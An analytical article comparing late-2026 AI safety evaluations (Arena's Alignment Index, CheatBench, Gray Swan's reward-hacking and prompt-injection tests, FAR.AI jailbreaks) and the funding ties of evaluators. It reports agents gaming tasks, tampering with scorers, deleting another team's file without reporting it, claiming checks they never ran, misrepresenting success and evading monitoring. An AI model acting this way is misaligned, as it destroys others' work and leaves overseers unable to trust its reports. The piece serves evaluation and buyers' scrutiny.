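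Matching models by company instead of version would supply more data but would be misleading. OpenAI's Sol model was version 5.6 in FAR.AI's July test, 6.1 in an Arena ranking in October and 6.2 in a Gray Swan report in November. Versions from one company can also differ widely. On Gray Swan's test of cheating by AI agents, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even tests of the same named version may not cover the same system, because a developer can change the filters around a closed model between July and December without renaming it.

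The table below shows what several evaluators found for two companies. Only the second and fourth rows compare the same two versions, and the first row covers a different kind of safety from the other three.

| Test | What it measures | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 (Grok 4.5) | 0 (Fable 5) |
| Arena's Alignment Index, October 2026 | Agents' conduct in real use; higher is better | 82.7 (Grok 4.7) | 83.2 (Opus 5.5) |
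| CheatBench, October 2026 | Cheating by agents | 78% (version not named) | 11% (Opus 5.5) |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Cheating by agents | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 4.1% (Opus 5.5) |

On Arena's index the two companies are practically level, while the other tests put them far apart.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena introduced the Alignment Index on 8 October 2026. The index combines three signals of how an agent behaved, and its first scores covered 27 models, based on 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own work. Arena reports that alignment is improving from one generation of models to the next, but that even the leading models still delete files without permission and claim to have run checks they never ran.

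A preference vote might not reveal either failure. A voter who compares two finished answers may never learn that one agent deleted a folder while working on the task, and a false claim to have checked something could make an answer more attractive.

Arena's summary of the index doesn't explain how it detects these incidents, or whether users' feedback affects the score. Its methods for a related leaderboard, Agent Arena, may be similar. Arena (2026) ranks agents there by how well they do their work, using a method called causal tracing "rather than pairwise votes". The software picks the model for each session at random, so that no model is favored with easier tasks, and records how the session goes. A model's score on any signal is the average outcome in its own sessions minus the average for a baseline mix of models. If 70% of tasks succeed with one model and 64% succeed with the baseline,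 the model scores six percentage points.

Users' opinions still count on that leaderboard. At its launch it averaged five signals, including whether the user clicked a button to approve the result and whether praise in the user's messages outnumbered complaints. These two signals record how satisfied the user was, but they aren't preference votes because nobody compares two answers. The other signals included how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

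The Alignment Index probably doesn't use preference votes either, since it draws on the same sort of sessions. It matters more whether the index counts approvals. Arena uses the term "bluffing" for an agent presenting incomplete work as complete. A user who falls for the bluff may well approve the result, so a score that relied on approvals would favour agents that deceive people successfully. Comparing an agent's claims with the log of its actions would avoid this, but the result would then depend on the grader. If the grader is another language model, buyers would want its error rate for each of the 27 models. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do, though that finding concerns which answer is better, not whether an agent misbehaved.

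Arena now measures agents' conduct separately from its text ratings. In July 2026 it also launched a leaderboard that combines human preference with factual accuracy. Both additions suggest that the company doesn't consider votes sufficient for measuring conduct or accuracy, which weakens the case for treating a high text rating as evidence of safety.

### Two tests of cheating

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built CheatBench to measure how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives examples such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. Mantas Mazeika, who co-authored the benchmark, said his team first noticed the problem in an earlier test of freelance jobs, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

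Gray Swan tests for *reward hacking*, its term for this kind of cheating, with 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that these cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

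Claude Opus 5.5 cheated rarely and Grok cheated often on both tests. The results for OpenAI's models are less consistent. Whitehead reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on Gray Swan's test. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with a rate of 0.8%. On CheatBench, Opus 5.5 came first and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second, at 39%. CheatBench probably included an OpenAI model, since IT Brew describes it as covering the major models, and any OpenAI model it included must have cheated at least 39% of the time. OpenAI may have improved its models between the two tests, since Gray Swan's report on GPT-6.2 Astra dates from November. It's also possible that the tests tempt agents in different ways.

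Differences between the best models on Gray Swan's test are also less certain than they look from the percentages. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never elsewhere, would score 0.8%, while one that cheated in all five of those runs would score 4%. A slightly different set of scenarios could easily have put another model first. The 47-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 is much more certain. Even if every agent either always or never cheated in a given scenario, which would make the averages as uncertain as possible, the margin of error on that gap would be under 30 points.

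### Why Grok 4.7 can do well on one and badly on the other

Arena and Gray Swan may both be right about Grok 4.7, even though their results differ. A test of cheating has to give the agent a tempting shortcut every time, whereas a request to tidy a spreadsheet may offer none. A buyer should therefore ask how often real work gives an agent the chance to cheat.

If agents cheated at the rates Gray Swan found, but only 1% of real sessions gave them a comparable opportunity, Grok 4.7 would cheat in 0.51% of sessions and Opus 5.5 in 0.04%. If Arena's score were the percentage of sessions without an incident, cheating would lower Grok 4.7's score by only about half a point more than Opus 5.5's.

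Chance could hide a difference that small. If sessions were divided evenly, each model would have about 3,300, and the difference between two scores near 83 would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. If a tenth of sessions offered an opportunity to cheat, Grok would fall behind by nearly 5 points, a gap that should have shown up in Arena's scores. On these assumptions, with perfect detection and no other differences between the models, the near-tie is compatible with opportunities to cheat in up to about 5% of sessions.

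Arena may calculate the score differently, so these figures show only that both results can be right. Evidence from real sessions makes low rates plausible. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions of people using coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Two per cent is far below most of the CheatBench figures, although Zhang counted only severe cases.

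The tests also cover different behaviour, but this explains less of their disagreement than one might expect. A model fails Gray Swan's test if it deletes another team's file, which closely resembles the unauthorised deletions that Arena reports. However, the overlap is only partial, and Grok might make up for more cheating by doing better on Arena's other signals.

How closely people supervise the agent could matter too. Mazeika told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. Someone who gives an agent a task on Arena can correct it partway through, while an agent in an automated test usually works alone.

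The remaining explanation is that Arena's grader may miss shortcuts that Gray Swan's researchers would catch. The researchers know which shortcuts are available in their own scenarios, so they know what to look for. Arena's grader has to work out what the agent was allowed to do in a stranger's project, and skilful cheating is the hardest kind to spot. If Grok hides its shortcuts better than Claude does, Arena's index would overstate how well Grok behaves.

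Running one detector on both sets of sessions would help separate these explanations. It would also help to count the Arena sessions that offered an opportunity to cheat and report their results separately. Until then, a hospital that plans to leave an agent unattended with a numerical target, such as shortening a waiting list, has good reason to give the cheating tests more weight. A hospital whose staff check each step of an agent's routine paperwork is in a situation closer to Arena's.

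### Good conduct and resistance to attack

We can't infer much about guardrails from either result. An agent can refuse every request for help with a weapon and still fake its work. It can also work honestly for anyone who asks, including a terrorist. The bookshop's assistant might never tell a customer who the murderer in a novel is, but still lie to the manager about having counted the stock.

Artificial Analysis' index shows how easily refusal behavior and agents' conduct get mixed up. Its announcement refers to recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing their goals, but the first version of the index covers only refusals and over-refusal, with agents' conduct left for later.

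Gray Swan reports the two kinds of result separately, so readers can compare them for the same model versions. Each chemical and biological figure below is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

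The models rank in the same order in every column, as expected if there is a general alignment factor. But there are only three models, and two come from the same developer and probably share much of their training. The chemical and biological tests also use the same method, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is valid.

Resistance to *prompt injection*, in which attackers hide instructions in something an agent reads, is a fourth measure, and it doesn't fit the pattern. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. These rates aren't comparable with the single-attempt figures in the table. No Google model was among the seven that cheated least, so a buyer most concerned about prompt injection would choose a different company from one most concerned about cheating.

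The model that did worst on the prompt-injection test also did worst when people attacked it. In a contest on Gray Swan's competition platform in November 2026, participants succeeded in 11.4% of attempts against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the highest rate, and 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra, the lowest. On the prompt-injection test, attackers succeeded against Nemotron 94.3% of the time. However, the two results aren't fully independent, because Gray Swan uses such contests to collect attacks for its benchmarks.

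Success in the contest was very unevenly spread, with only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) ever succeeding. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. Some of those who never succeeded may have given up after a few tries.

### Who pays the evaluators

Agreement between two evaluators is more convincing if neither depends on the other or on the companies they rank. Few of these evaluators are fully independent in that sense.

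Arena raised $150 million from investors led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office. On the day it launched the Alignment Index, it announced another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. It also sells evaluations. Wei-Lin Chiang, one of the platform's designers, told a conference in July that this business had brought annualised revenue to $100 million within eight months of its release (Chiang, *Closing Keynote*, 2026). Sacra's analysis of the business, *Arena as Live Benchmark for Agents*, describes AI labs as potential buyers of private evaluation runs. Arena therefore has commercial reasons both to keep developers happy and to protect the reputation of its rankings, since nobody would pay for them without it.

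Gray Swan is in a similar position. It says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also sells AI labs testing before release. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises comparisons of successive model versions and of different safeguards. A lab that buys this service could release whichever version best resists Gray Swan's attacks, then appear on Gray Swan's public tracker. This resembles private testing on Arena, except that the chosen version may really be harder to attack, at least with methods like Gray Swan's. The company keeps its benchmark questions private, which limits how far a customer could train for them.

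Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with NVIDIA, and a credit to Meta on the cheating test appears in the tracker's changelog. Nemotron did very badly, so working with Gray Swan does not appear to have helped NVIDIA get a good result. That is mildly reassuring, but one bad score can't rule out favourable treatment elsewhere.

Artificial Analysis has the closest ties to companies that make models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the list of risks behind the Safety Index is also part of NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench toolkit. The toolkit includes training methods for reducing those risks, so developers who use it will train their models to reduce roughly the risks the index measures. That could make models safer efficiently, but it could also raise their scores more than their safety.

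The Safety Index's partners include Gray Swan and Scale AI, which created one of the index's tests. If the index and Gray Swan's tracker ranked models alike, part of the reason could be that the same people influenced both. A comparison with results from FAR.AI or the Center for AI Safety would be more informative.

Both of those are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders to satisfy, but they can still depend on a few donors, or on developers for early access to models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists FAR.AI and Gray Swan among the outside organisations that tested models before release. The list covers what they tested, from biological misuse to prompt injection, but not whether the developer paid them. A buyer would need to know that for every evaluator, and whether the developer could see or choose among the results before publication.
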